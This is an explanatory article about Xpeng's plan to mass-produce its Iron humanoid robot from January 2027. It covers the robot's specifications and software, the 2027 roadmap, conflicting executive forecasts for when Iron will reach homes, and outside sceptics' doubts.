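# Xpeng's plan to mass-produce the Iron humanoid robot from January 2027 and bring it into homes

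## What Xpeng announced in November 2026

Xpeng is a Chinese electric car maker based in Guangzhou. In late November 2026, it said it would start mass-producing Iron, a humanoid robot about as tall as an adult, in January 2027. The robots are due to work first in Xpeng's own car showrooms and later in private homes, though the company's leaders have given different timelines for home use.

He Xiaopeng (He is the family name) founded Xpeng and is its chairman and chief executive. *From cars to humanoids* (Chen, 2026) reported that he also took direct charge of the robotics unit in June 2026, after spending at least one full day a week on it over the previous year. Brian Gu is the company's co-president, according to accounts of his November interview, though in October CNA's *China’s Xpeng targets overseas robotaxi trials next year* (2026) gave his title as vice-chairman and president.

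The robot is part of a wider change of direction. eWeek's *XPENG CEO Leads Humanoid Robot Push as Mass Production Nears* reports that Xpeng Motor became Xpeng Group earlier in 2026. According to Humanoid Guide's *Xpeng bets on Iron humanoid robot as it widens AI strategy*, He Xiaopeng now describes the company as built on cars, humanoid robots and flying cars.

### From a robot dog to Iron

Xpeng's first robots had four legs. Carscoops compares the early machine to the robot dogs that the American company Boston Dynamics pioneered. Xpeng switched to two legs in 2023, when, according to Humanoid Guide, the release of GPT-4 persuaded He Xiaopeng that AI had advanced far enough to run a walking robot. The first robot named Iron followed in November 2024.

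Xpeng then spent a year testing Iron in its own car production, where the robot tightened screws with a drill on the assembly line. Xpeng believed this was the easiest human job to replace. Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day new AI model powering robots robotaxis and flying cars* (2025) reports that the robot did the job less well than employees did, and that repairs and replacements made it too expensive to use at scale. So when Xpeng showed a rebuilt Iron in November 2025, it no longer planned to start in factories. Iron's first jobs would be guiding tours, helping shoppers and directing visitors, with household and factory work left for later (CGTN, 2025).

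That 2025 version had most of the current robot's features. *XPENG unveils next-generation humanoid robot IRON*, by Monika, describes an artificial spine and muscles, a soft outer skin and a curved display in the head. At the time, Xpeng expected to begin large-scale production by the end of 2026.

In September 2026 the first Iron walked off a new production line. It followed eight years of development and eight generations of four-legged and two-legged prototypes, according to Xpeng's release of 9 September 2026. The robotics business had also just raised more than $900 million from outside investors, at a valuation of over $6.3 billion. *XPeng puts humanoid robot production line into operation* (Wu, 2026) reports that IDG Capital led the round, the internet companies Tencent and Alibaba joined it, and Xpeng kept control of the business.

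Some headlines at this point reported mass production before it had begun, including Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI powered robot enters mass production in China*. One robot had left the production line in September, but what Xpeng calls hardware mass production, the regular building of robot bodies before any public sale, starts in January 2027.

### The robot and its specifications

The figures below are Xpeng's own. Most come from *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026), a report on He Xiaopeng's presentation by the Chinese car-industry news site Gasgoo. The walking speed comes from Live Science.

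| Feature | Production version of Iron |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 170 cm, 62 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 76, of which 21 in each hand, 9 in the hips and waist, 3 in the neck |
| Touch points | more than 1,500 |
| Processors | three Turing chips, together 2,250 trillion operations per second |
| Battery | solid-state; 20 minutes of charging for 1.5 hours of operation |
| Top walking speed | about 2 metres per second |

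A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a joint can move. A simple hinge has one. A human shoulder has three, because the arm can swing forwards, swing sideways and rotate. Iron has 76 degrees of freedom, 42 of them in its hands. Excluding the neck, hips and waist, 22 remain for the arms, legs and any other moving parts. The hands' mobility matters much more for household work than for guiding showroom visitors, but He Xiaopeng conceded at the presentation that their capabilities are still at an early stage.

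AAP's *XPENG Unveils AI Tech Tree Strategy Upgrade to Reshape Future Mobility*, a company release from 2025, lists the first Iron with 60 joints and 200 degrees of freedom, compared with 76 degrees of freedom for the newer robot. Even if all 60 joints could turn in three directions, the total would be only 180, so Xpeng probably counted differently at the time. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that the newer robot moves less freely.

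Every powered movement needs an actuator, the unit of motor, gearing and sensors that drives a joint. The motor spins fast but with little force, so gears reduce the speed and increase the force. The sensors measure the joint's position and load so the controller can correct its next command. A humanoid has dozens of actuators, and each can wear out or break.

Iron also has touch sensors in its arms, hips and legs. Xpeng advertises tactile coverage of more than 80%, but that figure applies to key areas of the body, not its whole surface (Monika, 2026, *XPENG unveils Turing embodied intelligence architecture, advancing AI across vehicles and robots*).

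Xpeng bases its software on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers train the model on many examples instead of writing rules for every situation. The second generation, which Xpeng presented in 2025, removed an intermediate language layer between visual input and action, according to KrASIA's *Xpeng’s next chapter lies in physical AI, says CEO He Xiaopeng*. In November 2026 Xpeng presented a newer version of its VLA 2.0 model, together with the Turing architecture, a common design for its cars and robots. Motorionline's *XPENG svela Turing Physical AI e il robot IRON* also calls this architecture VLA 3.0.

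Monika describes three layers in the architecture. System 2 interprets the goal, reasons about it and plans the task. System 1 decides on actions based on what is happening around the robot, and System 0 handles real-time control. If a visitor asked Iron to show them a certain car, System 2 would identify the car and plan the visit, System 1 would choose a way through the crowd, and System 0 would keep the robot walking and upright. To train these abilities, Xpeng collects data from more than 250 use cases in 15 job categories.

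Most of the computing happens inside the robot, on the Turing chips that Xpeng designed for its cars. He Xiaopeng called this a "strong edge, weak cloud" design. It lets Iron find its way around without a network connection, after walking through a new place once to make a map. Iron can also recharge itself, standing or sitting. Xpeng presents this as round-the-clock availability, although the battery figures allow a little under 20 hours of work a day, with 20 minutes of charging after every 90 minutes of work.

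### On stage and at the motor show

He Xiaopeng presented this version on 25 November 2026 at AI Day, Xpeng's technology event in Guangzhou. Iron walked onto the stage, spoke in Chinese and English and interacted with journalists, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). Xinhua's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON takes the stage* (2026) also reports a live exchange between the robot and He.

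Xpeng said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely. Through remote control, or teleoperation, a person can make a robot do things that its own software cannot, and an audience has no easy way to tell. Robot demonstrations have tended to rely on some remote control or on pre-programmed motion, as CleanTechnica (2026) noted when the first Iron left the production line.

Xpeng says that no operator controlled Iron during the November demonstrations, and TechNode attributes the claim to the company. Xpeng had already made the same claim about the robot in general in *More than $900 million raised*. A robot without an operator can still play back a speech and gestures that engineers prepared in advance. The conversation with journalists is better evidence of autonomy than the speech, since their questions are harder to script. But it mainly demonstrates language ability, and is little evidence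 that Iron can do household tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

He Xiaopeng pitched Iron for paid work, saying it should be a "qualified working partner", not a giant toy that goes back to the warehouse after the show. Xpeng intends it to supplement human workers, not replace them, according to *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (Adorno, 2026). He Xiaopeng said Iron "certainly won't be a perfect employee" and for now suits stable, repetitive tasks. It can withstand splashes but cannot work outdoors in the rain. Xpeng plans to add abilities through software updates after production begins.

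Two days later, on 27 November, eight Irons appeared at the opening of the Guangzhou Auto Show. They received visitors at Xpeng's stand, led them round the exhibits and explained the cars' features, and Iron also took part in the company's press conference, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch in Second Half of Next Year* (2026). This was close to a rehearsal for the showroom job. Having eight robots guide strangers through a crowded, noisy show is a somewhat harder test than putting one robot on a stage. Gasgoo does not report how often staff had to step in.

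The tasks at the stand also fit the direction of Xpeng's research over the past year. At the 2025 event, the company showed Iron walking on a catwalk. Since then, according to Gasgoo, it has shifted its effort from walking to the abilities a commercial job requires, including conversation in more than a dozen languages.

### The roadmap for 2027

Xpeng gave the same sequence of dates at both November events and added the worldwide step at the motor show:

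- **January 2027:** hardware mass production begins. He Xiaopeng said that the first unit had passed production validation and that the factory and its automated assembly line were already in place.
- **First quarter of 2027:** Iron works on trial in selected Xpeng stores in China, as a shopping guide. He Xiaopeng called this an internship.
- **Second quarter of 2027:** the official launch, at which Xpeng will announce prices.
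- **Second half of 2027:** the global rollout.

The store trial comes before the launch because Xpeng owns the stores, knows the products Iron has to explain and can send an engineer when something goes wrong. Gasgoo expects other businesses to decide whether to order the robots based on their efficiency, stability and running costs in the stores. Guiding is the robots' first job, and He Xiaopeng named training, livestreaming and hosting events as the next ones.

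It is less clear when customers outside Xpeng will receive a robot, because reporters describe the second-quarter step differently. TechNode calls it an external launch and Gasgoo a commercial launch. Kitson (2026), in *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027*, goes furthest and describes it as general availability, which suggests that anyone could buy one by June. In its September release, Xpeng committed only to deliveries in China and abroad sometime in 2027, which supports a more cautious reading. Gu told CNA in October that Iron would work in stores before Xpeng offered it to external customers, which is consistent with all of these accounts.

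The safest reading is that outside customers will learn the price and terms at the second-quarter launch, and that deliveries will follow sometime before the end of the year, with buyers abroad waiting until the second half. The roadmap doesn't mention households. It implies that the buyers will be commercial partners, meaning businesses and institutions that would use Iron much as Xpeng's own stores do.

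### What Gu told CNBC

The promise about homes comes from an interview Gu gave to the American business channel CNBC in the same week. According to Kitson, Gu expects Iron to enter homes in one to two years and help with chores. *Xpeng’s ‘human-like’ robot will hit homes in ‘one to two years’* (Poultney, 2026) puts "one to two years" in quotation marks, so those words are probably Gu's own. The rest has reached most readers as paraphrase, and Kitson's article is credited to another outlet, Business AM.

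Kitson also reports Gu as saying that Xpeng aims to sell tens of thousands of robots in 2027 and that robotics may offer a more straightforward path to profit than cars. According to the article, Iron is expected to cost about as much as one of Xpeng's cars. It would first work as a sales assistant in the company's shops before entering homes.

One to two years from the interview means some time between late 2027 and late 2028. "Enter homes" could mean a few dozen robots in the homes of selected customers, or a product that any family could order. Kitson's account is also vague about the chores. Xpeng's representatives had told Live Science in September, at the Berlin electronics fair IFA, that the robots would help with cleaning and folding laundry, but they said only that this would happen "one day".

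Gu's forecast is much firmer than what company staff were saying less than three months earlier. It is also earlier than He Xiaopeng's estimate at AI Day of around 2029 or later for broader household adoption.

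## Three answers to when Iron will reach homes

Most reports cut Gu's forecast short, which makes it seem further from He's than it is. A Bangla-language article by bdnews24.com (2026), based on the CNBC interview, gives a longer version. In it, Gu says Xpeng will first use the robots successfully in commercial settings and then, perhaps another one to two years later, can begin to think about sending them into homes. The one to two years therefore run from commercial success rather than from the interview, and at the end of them Xpeng would only begin planning for home use, before any deliveries.

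This article gives Gu's words in translation, so the exact phrasing is uncertain, but a translator is unlikely to have invented two conditions. Headlines omitted both conditions. The headline on Poultney's article puts Iron's arrival in homes at "one to two years", and TecStudio's *XPENG prevê robôs humanoides fazendo tarefas domésticas em até dois anos* (2026) gives two years as the limit for household tasks. Even bdnews24.com's own headline puts robots doing housework within two years.

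He expects the robots to reach homes later, after they have succeeded in workplaces. A third group, mostly outside the company, doubts that either timetable is long enough.

### Gu: homes one to two years after the shops

Under Gu's forecast, when Xpeng starts planning for homes depends on what it would count as commercial success. If a good trial in its own stores in early 2027 is enough, planning could start between spring 2028 and spring 2029. If success means that outside customers are using robots they paid for, planning could start between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029, since bdnews24.com puts the first customer deliveries towards the end of 2027. In either case, robots would reach homes some time after planning starts.

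The longer version of the CNBC remark is close to what Gu said in March 2025. According to the South China Morning Post's *Xpeng says robotics industry will get bigger than automotive sector*, Gu told a video briefing that it might take half a decade before humanoid robots were available in households, or until about March 2030. If the short version were right, Gu would have brought that estimate forward by 16 to 28 months.

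Gu's view of where Iron will work first has changed more. In 2025 Gu named factories and retail outlets. By November 2026 Gu had dropped factories and spoke of offices, shops and lobbies at a press session on the day Xpeng presented the robot. *对话何小鹏* (Zhou, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, is an edited transcript of that session, where Gu and He both answered questions.

The best argument that Iron could reach homes soon after shops is that a shop resembles a home in ways that a factory does not. Strangers walk up to the robot, people ask for things in their own words, and the furniture is often moved. Song (2026), in *小鹏造机器人，没有订单也可以先量产*, is critical of the plan overall but accepts the value of starting in Xpeng's own stores, where the company can collect data, run trials and correct the robot's errors, and each round should improve the next.

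A showroom guide mostly walks, points and talks. Working as one should help Iron move safely among people and understand what they want, but it should help much less with chores such as folding towels.

Xpeng plans to address that gap with software. He told the press session that the hardest part at present is making a reliable, stable and safe body that can be manufactured in volume. From the first quarter of 2027, the company intends to keep that body fairly constant and improve the AI that runs on it. A robot could then gain household skills after it leaves the factory, much as a phone gets new apps.

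To train those skills, Xpeng collects examples at its own site of about 50,000 square metres, which it calls a data factory. Zhou lists four kinds of data: recordings from a person's point of view, data from remotely controlled robots, simulations, and material from the internet. He admitted that the many functions the team developed in the third quarter of 2026 still work only one at a time. Most housework requires combining several. Clearing a table, for example, takes walking, recognising objects, gripping them in different ways and deciding where each one goes.

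Gu's remaining argument, which he made to CNBC, is that the technology is advancing so quickly that household robots are only a matter of time. Xpeng's staff made a similar case at the IFA fair in September 2026, Live Science reported. They compared humanoids with the smartphones of the mid-2000s and expected robots to spread on a similar scale over the next few years. He Xiaopeng has also said that robots could multiply far faster than cars once they are capable enough, according to Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng predicts 2027 will mark the dawn of mass-produced robots*. In this most favourable case for Gu, robots could still spread quickly through homes after a late start.

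In November, He also used the smartphone comparison to support a slower timetable. He said it took several years and several product generations after the first iPhone for smartphones to become popular worldwide. Iron's first production version comes out in 2027, so if robots followed the same course, households would adopt them in the early 2030s.

### The household tasks that Xpeng has named

Xpeng representatives have mentioned quite a few household tasks, usually in passing or in answer to a question. The table lists the tasks and shows how firm each statement was.

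| Task | Who named it, and when | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores in general | Gu, to CNBC, November 2026 | A forecast that depends on commercial success |
| Cleaning | Xpeng staff at IFA, September 2026 | "One day" |
| Folding laundry | Xpeng staff at IFA, September 2026 | "One day" |
| Simple household situations, not specified | He, 25 November 2026 | The intended starting point, without a date |
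| Cooking, for example Western dishes or sweet-and-sour ribs | He, 25 November 2026 | Hard to do at first |
| Looking after children | He, 25 November 2026 | Hard to do at first |
| Looking after elderly people | He, 25 November 2026 | Hard to do at first |
| Being a companion | He, in a statement at IFA, September 2026 | A long-term aim |

None of these is a promise with a task, a date and a product that a customer could order. Cleaning and folding laundry are aspirations. He mentioned cooking and care to lower expectations, because people often expect a household robot to do them.

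He Xiaopeng's answer about simple situations is the closest of the three to a commitment. When a reporter asked which household tasks would come first, he said that Xpeng could not yet disclose its plan for homes, but that it should become a commercial product in the not-too-distant future and that the first version would cover only 60% to 70% of household situations.

That figure is very ambitious, even though He offered it as a limit. Zhidongxi's *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026) reports that He had also conceded at AI Day that Iron cannot yet use very many tools. The percentage is hard to judge because He did not define a household situation. Answering questions, carrying a parcel to the kitchen and reminding someone to take a pill could all count, and a robot might do many such things without taking over any of the work that fills a family's day. Cooking and care, which He set aside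 for later, are a large part of that work.

### He: useful work first, homes around 2029 or later

TechNode took He's estimate for household adoption from the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, and two other Chinese reports confirm it. In Zhou's transcript, He says that robots may have to wait until after 2029 to enter homes, workplaces and factories more widely. Eastmoney's *何小鹏：做机器人比做汽车难20倍 2029年后高阶通用机器人将更大范围地走入人类生活* (2026), a reprint from Beijing Business Today, gives the same date and also names factories. He therefore expects general-purpose robots to need until then to spread anywhere, not only in homes, which the English summary leaves out. The Chinese expression for "after 2029" can include 2029 itself, so TechNode's "around 2029 or later" is a fair translation.

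The date applies to high-level general-purpose robots, which He defines as robots that take instructions by voice, work around the clock for years, and need few people to look after them. He expects the number of robots to reach the tens of thousands, and perhaps the hundred-thousand range, before 2029. Beijing Business Today describes even that as small-batch production.

In July 2026, He Xiaopeng made a bolder forecast, that Xpeng would sell a million robots by 2030 (Ren, 2026, *Race against Tesla*). If the range he gave in November applies to Xpeng, either most of those sales would have to come in a single year or he has become more cautious since July.

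The case for putting work first starts with money. ITHome's *何小鹏：机器人产业规模将超汽车，关键是做出高等级机器人、跑通商业模型* (2026) describes He Xiaopeng as extremely optimistic about the long term and cautious about the short term. In his view, robotics will become a bigger industry than cars, but the whole world market may now be only tens of thousands of robots. A buyer who needs a lot of staff to look after a robot that does only a few tasks will never recover the cost.

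This argument is stronger for homes than for shops. According to Zhidongxi, Iron can contact an administrator when it meets an obstacle in its work, and it cuts its own power and calls for help after a fall that causes serious damage. Employees can respond in a showroom, but in a home the administrator would be the person who bought the robot to save effort. A robot that asks for help five times a day may still be worth having in a shop with ten employees, but a family would probably switch it off.

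Safety is He's other condition. He told reporters that a household robot must be very safe and very good at protecting the people around it. Cars drive on roads under traffic rules, he said, but a robot may work in any space with any tool, so engineers struggle to define the limits of what it might do. Large AI models have raised the best performance a robot can reach, but its worst performance still depends on software rules, algorithms and dependable hardware. The worst performance matters most at home, where, for example, a 62-kilogram machine could fall on someone.

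He Xiaopeng has also had some experience with a robot dog at home. He had expected a four-legged robot to be the safer choice for a family because it resembles a pet, but it bumped into the furniture and could not turn round beside a bedside table as easily as a cat or dog can. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a robot that works well in open space can struggle in an ordinary bedroom. He added that people might accept a robot more readily if it has skin and moves slowly, and Xpeng has designed Iron accordingly.

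### A scale for robot independence

He had already explained in February 2025 why homes should come late. Pandaily's *XPeng CEO He Xiaopeng Shares Vision for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a five-level scale that He adapted from the levels of automated driving:

- **L1:** a person operates the robot completely.
- **L2:** the robot carries out pre-programmed movements and keeps its balance, under constant supervision.
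- **L3:** it works independently in situations for which engineers have trained it, but a person may have to step in.
- **L4:** it learns for itself, adapts to complex tasks and works with others, with very little supervision.
- **L5:** it matches or exceeds human intelligence and physical ability, and acts independently within the law and ethical limits.

He Xiaopeng placed the humanoids of early 2025 at L2 and named L3 as the goal for Iron. He thought general-purpose robots would have to reach L4 before they could truly enter households, and that this would take several more years.

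The showroom job is typical L3 work, since Xpeng can train the robot on the building and the cars, and staff are close by. Every home has a different layout, objects and habits, and Xpeng's engineers will not have trained the robot in any of them. On the scale set out by He Xiaopeng, Gu's chief executive, moving from shops to homes therefore takes a higher level of ability, and a year of good work in shops would not show that Iron has reached it. This is the best reply to Gu's forecast.

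But the scale sets no test for any level. "Very little supervision" could mean one intervention a day or one a year, so Xpeng could announce L4 whenever it liked. He's condition would be much more useful to a buyer if it included a number, such as how many times a person has to help per hundred hours of work.

He Xiaopeng applied the same thinking at AI Day in November 2025. He said that tightening screws in factories and doing chores in homes were not yet the best uses for humanoids, according to GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025). He cited the wear that the factory trial had revealed and said that making one hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years. He also called safety the biggest challenge.

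Those reasons explain why Xpeng chose to have Iron work as a guide and shop assistant, jobs that barely require hands. BGR's *Xpeng Debuts Humanoid Robot With Synthetic Skin* contrasted this decision with the approach of 1X, a robot maker that was asking customers to pay $20,000 for a household robot and give it access to their homes to train the robot. Xpeng preferred to train Iron on its own premises.

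Three days after the 2026 event, He Xiaopeng said touch was the main technical problem left to solve. According to Eastmoney's *何小鹏：机器人交付后首年预计实现良好盈利* (2026), he said Iron can already combine whole-body movement with sight and hearing, and Xpeng hopes for breakthroughs in sensing pressure and torque in 2026 or 2027. A robot needs a fine sense of touch to wash glasses, though not to work as a guide. Even if the breakthroughs come on time, Xpeng would still have to turn them into reliable skills, which fits a date around 2029 better than one in 2028.

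### Whether Gu and He can both be right

Gu's and He's answers can both be right if Gu means the first robots in some homes and He means broad household adoption. Xpeng could place a few hundred robots with selected families in 2028 or 2029, learn from them, and sell to the general public in the 2030s. This is consistent with He's remarks, since he expects a first household version fairly soon that handles only simple situations.

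Xpeng's sales plan also leaves few robots for homes. About 98% of planned production will go to commercial partners, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026). If Xpeng sold 20,000 robots in a year, the remaining 2% would be 400, enough for a trial in homes but far too few for a product that any family can order.

In the longer version of Gu's remark, the two men are even closer to agreement. Planning for homes that starts between 2028 and the end of 2029 would naturally lead to broad adoption after 2029. They would contradict each other only if Gu meant that ordinary families would have a robot doing their chores by late 2028. His full answer does not say that, and it would require L4 ability within two years of a showroom trial that has not yet begun.

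For broad adoption, He Xiaopeng's date is the better guide. He runs the robotics unit and has described what a robot must be able to do before it spreads, while Gu gave a period with an uncertain starting point. The company's record also favours the later date. In March 2025, Xpeng planned to mass-produce humanoid robots for the consumer market by the end of 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. The start of production has since slipped by only a few weeks, to January 2027, but households are no longer the first intended customers. By August 2026, He Xiaopeng was describing the buyers of 2027 as outside customers in retail and services, according to *何小鹏：人形机器人今年开启规模化量产* (Huang, 2026).

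### Outsiders who expect a longer wait

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has made the best-known technical case against household humanoids. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that robots will not learn to use their hands from videos of people at work, as companies hope, because video contains no information about touch. He also warned that large two-legged robots are dangerous to stand near when they lose their balance. He thinks the humanoids that eventually succeed will probably have wheels and look much less like people.

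Xpeng's chief executive accepts much of this. He told the November press session that some things are hard to imitate from vision alone, and that physical-world data is valuable because it includes touch and temperature. Xpeng has given Iron touch sensors and collects data with real robots as well as from video, so Brooks's criticism applies to it less than to a company that relies on video. But the chief executive hopes for breakthroughs in touch within about a year, while Brooks thinks the field has barely started on the problem.

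In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, raised a different worry when it warned of the risk of a bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokeswoman Li Chao said that China had more than 150 companies making them, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Xpeng, a carmaker, is one of those newcomers. Li said that a flood of very similar products could crowd out research.

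The warning was about investment and gave no date for household robots, but a bubble can delay even a technology that works. If investors lose patience before robots earn money, companies cut the research that household robots depend on. Xpeng is better protected than most because it raised more than $900 million in 2026. But KrASIA observed that the company must still prove it can fund long-term investment in robots and self-driving from its own finances, and called humanoids "a long-term vision rather than a commercial reality".

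Financial analysts have been more positive about carmakers, though not because of homes. The brokerage Pacific Securities, which Pandaily cited in February 2025, argued that carmakers have an advantage in humanoids because factories offer repetitive, standardised tasks and because companies can adapt the AI from their cars. Xpeng's own trial has since weakened the argument about factories. On adapting the AI, He is more cautious than the analysts. In November, He said that navigation can carry over, but that robots make greater demands on language understanding, task planning and whole-body control.

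Song, who attended the AI Day presentation and writes for the Chinese business site Huxiu, raises the most detailed doubts about the current plan. When Song wrote, Xpeng had not disclosed the size of any outside orders, so it is preparing to mass-produce Iron before showing that anyone else wants it. Song also thinks that He Xiaopeng presented Iron rather like a car, focusing on the skin, the waist and the battery, and that a robot's human warmth does not prove that it is useful.

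Song then supposes that Iron works well in Xpeng's stores and can receive visitors, explain the cars and arrange test drives. Another company would still need a robot that presents that company's brand, knows its customers and connects to its sales system. Much of what Iron learns about selling Xpeng cars would be useless there, so success in Xpeng's stores might not lead quickly to work for other companies.

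Song does not predict when robots will enter homes, but Song's argument matters for Gu's forecast of one to two years, which starts from commercial success. If outside customers are slow to come, that period may not begin until 2028 or 2029.

Sources also disagree about when Xpeng will announce Iron's commercial model. Song says He Xiaopeng will announce it at AI Day in 2028, while Zhidongxi expects the details at the official launch in 2027. If Song is right, Xpeng will still be working out how customers pay when, by Gu's most optimistic estimate, it should already be planning for homes.

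Zhidongxi was more favourable to Xpeng but judged Iron's abilities similarly. It reported that the company is moving from demonstrations towards practical use, but that the robot's work is still limited to guiding and explaining, and it has to show that it can complete tasks in real settings.

### Where the three part

Gu, He and the sceptics agree that robots will work in shops before homes. They differ first on how much of what a robot learns in a shop it can use in a home. Gu's short interval between the two makes sense only if much of it carries over. By contrast, He treats the home as a higher level of difficulty, and Brooks doubts that current methods will teach robots to use their hands well. Gu's view would be stronger if robots often handled ordinary objects in unfamiliar rooms without help.

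He Xiaopeng and Brooks also disagree about safety. He thinks better software and hardware can make the robot safe, while Brooks sees a danger in the two-legged body itself. If Brooks is right, software updates will not be enough, and a household robot may need a different shape.

The other disagreements are commercial. Xpeng believes its car business gives it the suppliers, chips and manufacturing skill to build robots in large numbers, and that customers will follow. Song and the Chinese planners worry that production is running ahead of demand. What the robot can do without help must also be worth its price to a household, and by He Xiaopeng's own reckoning, a robot that needs constant attention fails that test at almost any price.

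## What Xpeng's car business gives the robot

According to Jin (2026), in *XPeng признала*, He Xiaopeng said in September 2026 that humanoid robots are about 20 times harder to develop than cars. He explained that Xpeng had been slow to show its robots mainly because it could not yet mass-produce them. He gave no unit for the figure, so it only expresses how hard he finds the work.

Gaorong Ventures, which invested in the robot business in August, was more encouraging. It said that Xpeng was "systematically transferring" its research, supply chain and manufacturing systems from cars to robots, according to Yicai Global's *Xpeng's Robotics Unit to Secure Over USD900 Million in First Fundraiser* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the car business helps much more with some parts of Iron than with others.

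The car business is large enough to matter. Xpeng delivered a record 118,390 cars in the third quarter of 2026 (Monika, 2026, *XPENG posts record Q3 revenue and vehicle deliveries*), or nearly 1,300 a day. The company expects to deliver 169,000 to 174,000 in the fourth quarter, according to JRJ's *小鹏集团第三季度总收入242.8亿元同比增长19.1%，净亏损8.7亿元* (2026). The monthly totals in Xpeng's second-quarter results release (2026) add up to about 166,000 cars for the first half, so meeting the fourth-quarter forecast would bring the year's total to roughly 455,000.

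### The Turing chip

The Turing chip is the clearest case of a part that moves from car to robot unchanged. Xpeng originally designed it for driving, according to DIGITIMES's *XPeng's Turing chip expands beyond cars* (2026). Iron has three of the chips, the same set-up as Xpeng's P7 Ultra and the top version of its G9, according to *中国机器人进入“苹果模式”* (TOP Innovation Zone Research Institute, 2026), an analysis of the Chinese robot supply chain. The analysis also cites trade-media estimates that Xpeng spent more than 1 billion yuan developing the chip.

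If a company developed such a chip only for robots and built 500 robots with three chips each, the 1 billion yuan development cost would come to about 2 million yuan per robot. Xpeng aims to ship nearly a million Turing chips in 2026, almost all of them in cars, which would reduce that cost to about 3,000 yuan per robot. The target looks high, since it would take more than two chips in every car Xpeng expects to deliver this year. But even at the roughly 200,000 chips shipped so far, the development cost would be only about 15,000 yuan per robot. The institute puts the current cost of a single chip at 2,500 to 3,000 yuan.

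A start-up that builds 500 robots would buy a chip from someone else, so Xpeng's advantage is smaller than this sum suggests. Xpeng gets a cheaper chip, a closer fit with its own software and some protection from American export controls. He Xiaopeng has argued that a general-purpose chip may offer 100 functions when a company needs only 20, and that the other 80 waste money and power. Wasted power is a bigger problem in a robot that runs for 90 minutes on a charge than in a car.

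Brian Gu told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that Xpeng is open to supplying Iron's Turing chips to other robot companies (Sun, 2026, *何小鹏：人形机器人定价将超30万元*). More sales would further reduce the cost of each chip, but the chip would no longer distinguish Iron from its rivals.

### From driving to moving a body

Xpeng uses the same family of vision-language-action (VLA) models in its cars and robots. According to DoNews's *IRON走下产线，小鹏把汽车能力装进另一种智能体* (2026), an opinion column broadly favourable to the company, the robot can reuse the language understanding, the training tools, the computing platform and the software that turns camera images into a form the model can process. By the same account, Xpeng has to start again on the data about handling objects, the way the model represents actions, and the limits that keep those actions safe.

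He Xiaopeng made the gap sound wider at AI Day, when he said that a robot needs a completely different brain from a car because a car has at most three or four degrees of freedom and Iron has 76, as Song reports. If each degree of freedom could only move forwards, move back or stay still, a car with four would have 81 possible combinations at any moment, and Iron would have about 2 followed by 36 zeros. Most of those combinations are useless and many would make the robot fall over, so the model has to learn which few are worth using.

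The robot also has much less data to learn from than the cars do. Cars record driving data in a fairly standard form during their owners' everyday trips. Nobody has a comparable fleet of robots doing chores such as folding towels. According to DoNews, robot data also has to cover many objects, rooms and tasks, and include many failed attempts.

Xpeng can apply its experience from cars in collecting data, picking out the rare cases worth learning from, retraining the model and testing it again. Monika reports that Iron's data facility uses processing and evaluation tools from the car business. This should save Xpeng months of building tools, though the recordings still have to come from people and robots.

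It is less clear how much the cars' language understanding will help Iron. DoNews counts it among the parts that Iron can reuse, but He Xiaopeng has said that robots need more of it than cars do. A driver asks the car for a destination or a cooler cabin, while someone at home might tell the robot to "put that away", and it would have to work out what "that" is and where it belongs.

### Sensors, batteries and suppliers

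Iron has four cameras, an ultrasonic sensor and nine microphones, according to Zhidongxi. Apart from the number of microphones, this hardware is familiar to a carmaker. Business Recorder's *Chinese automaker Xpeng touts AI pivot in face of fierce competition* (2026) says more generally that cars and robots share much of their sensor technology and other hardware.

Xpeng has given Iron a version of automatic emergency braking, which stops a car before it hits someone. The sensing carries over well from cars, but the stopping doesn't, because a car can lock its wheels and stay upright, while a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may topple onto the person it was meant to avoid.

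Iron needs its own battery pack, though Xpeng's knowledge of charging, cooling and monitoring car batteries will help. A car's pack weighs several times as much as the whole robot, and Iron is due to enter production with solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid inside an ordinary lithium battery with a solid material. This can make a battery safer and lighter for the energy it stores.

Purchasing is a stronger point. The TOP institute, citing trade media, reports that more than 85% of the robot's suppliers also supply Xpeng's cars. Xpeng already knows these companies' prices and quality, and a supplier that earns most of its money from Xpeng's cars has good reason to take a small robot order seriously. Song makes a similar argument and adds that carmakers know how to develop new suppliers, manage costs and control quality, which should help them avoid some mistakes in moving from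 prototype to production.

However, the 85% is a share of companies and doesn't measure how much Xpeng spends with each. The car suppliers could be providing wiring, metal parts and connectors while a few newcomers provide the most expensive and difficult components. Xpeng also has less of an advantage in simple parts, because any robot maker can buy frames, shells and assembly work in the phone industry's old manufacturing centres, such as Shenzhen and Dongguan. Lens Technology, which started out making phone glass, supplies all 132 main metal structural parts for a humanoid from the phone maker Honor.

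Xpeng also applies its carmaking experience to quality control. Its robot line includes more than 600 AI-based inspection items and over 1,000 "automotive-grade" tests of the finished robot, according to Monika. An automated line also records each assembly step, so engineers can trace a fault to its source. But car standards don't show how long a finger joint will last, and unlike a car, Iron cannot work in the rain, despite the "automotive-grade" label.

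### Nearly 10,000 colleagues and 731 stores

At AI Day, He Xiaopeng said that nearly 10,000 hardware, software and production staff from the car division were supporting the robot's development. Gasgoo reports the number but not how much of their time goes to the robot. Xpeng is spending nearly 3 billion yuan on robot research in 2026, which would be only about 300,000 yuan per person even if none of it went on equipment, prototypes or computing. Most of the 10,000 are therefore probably helping part-time, or the car division is paying their wages, in which case the robot costs Xpeng more than the official figure.

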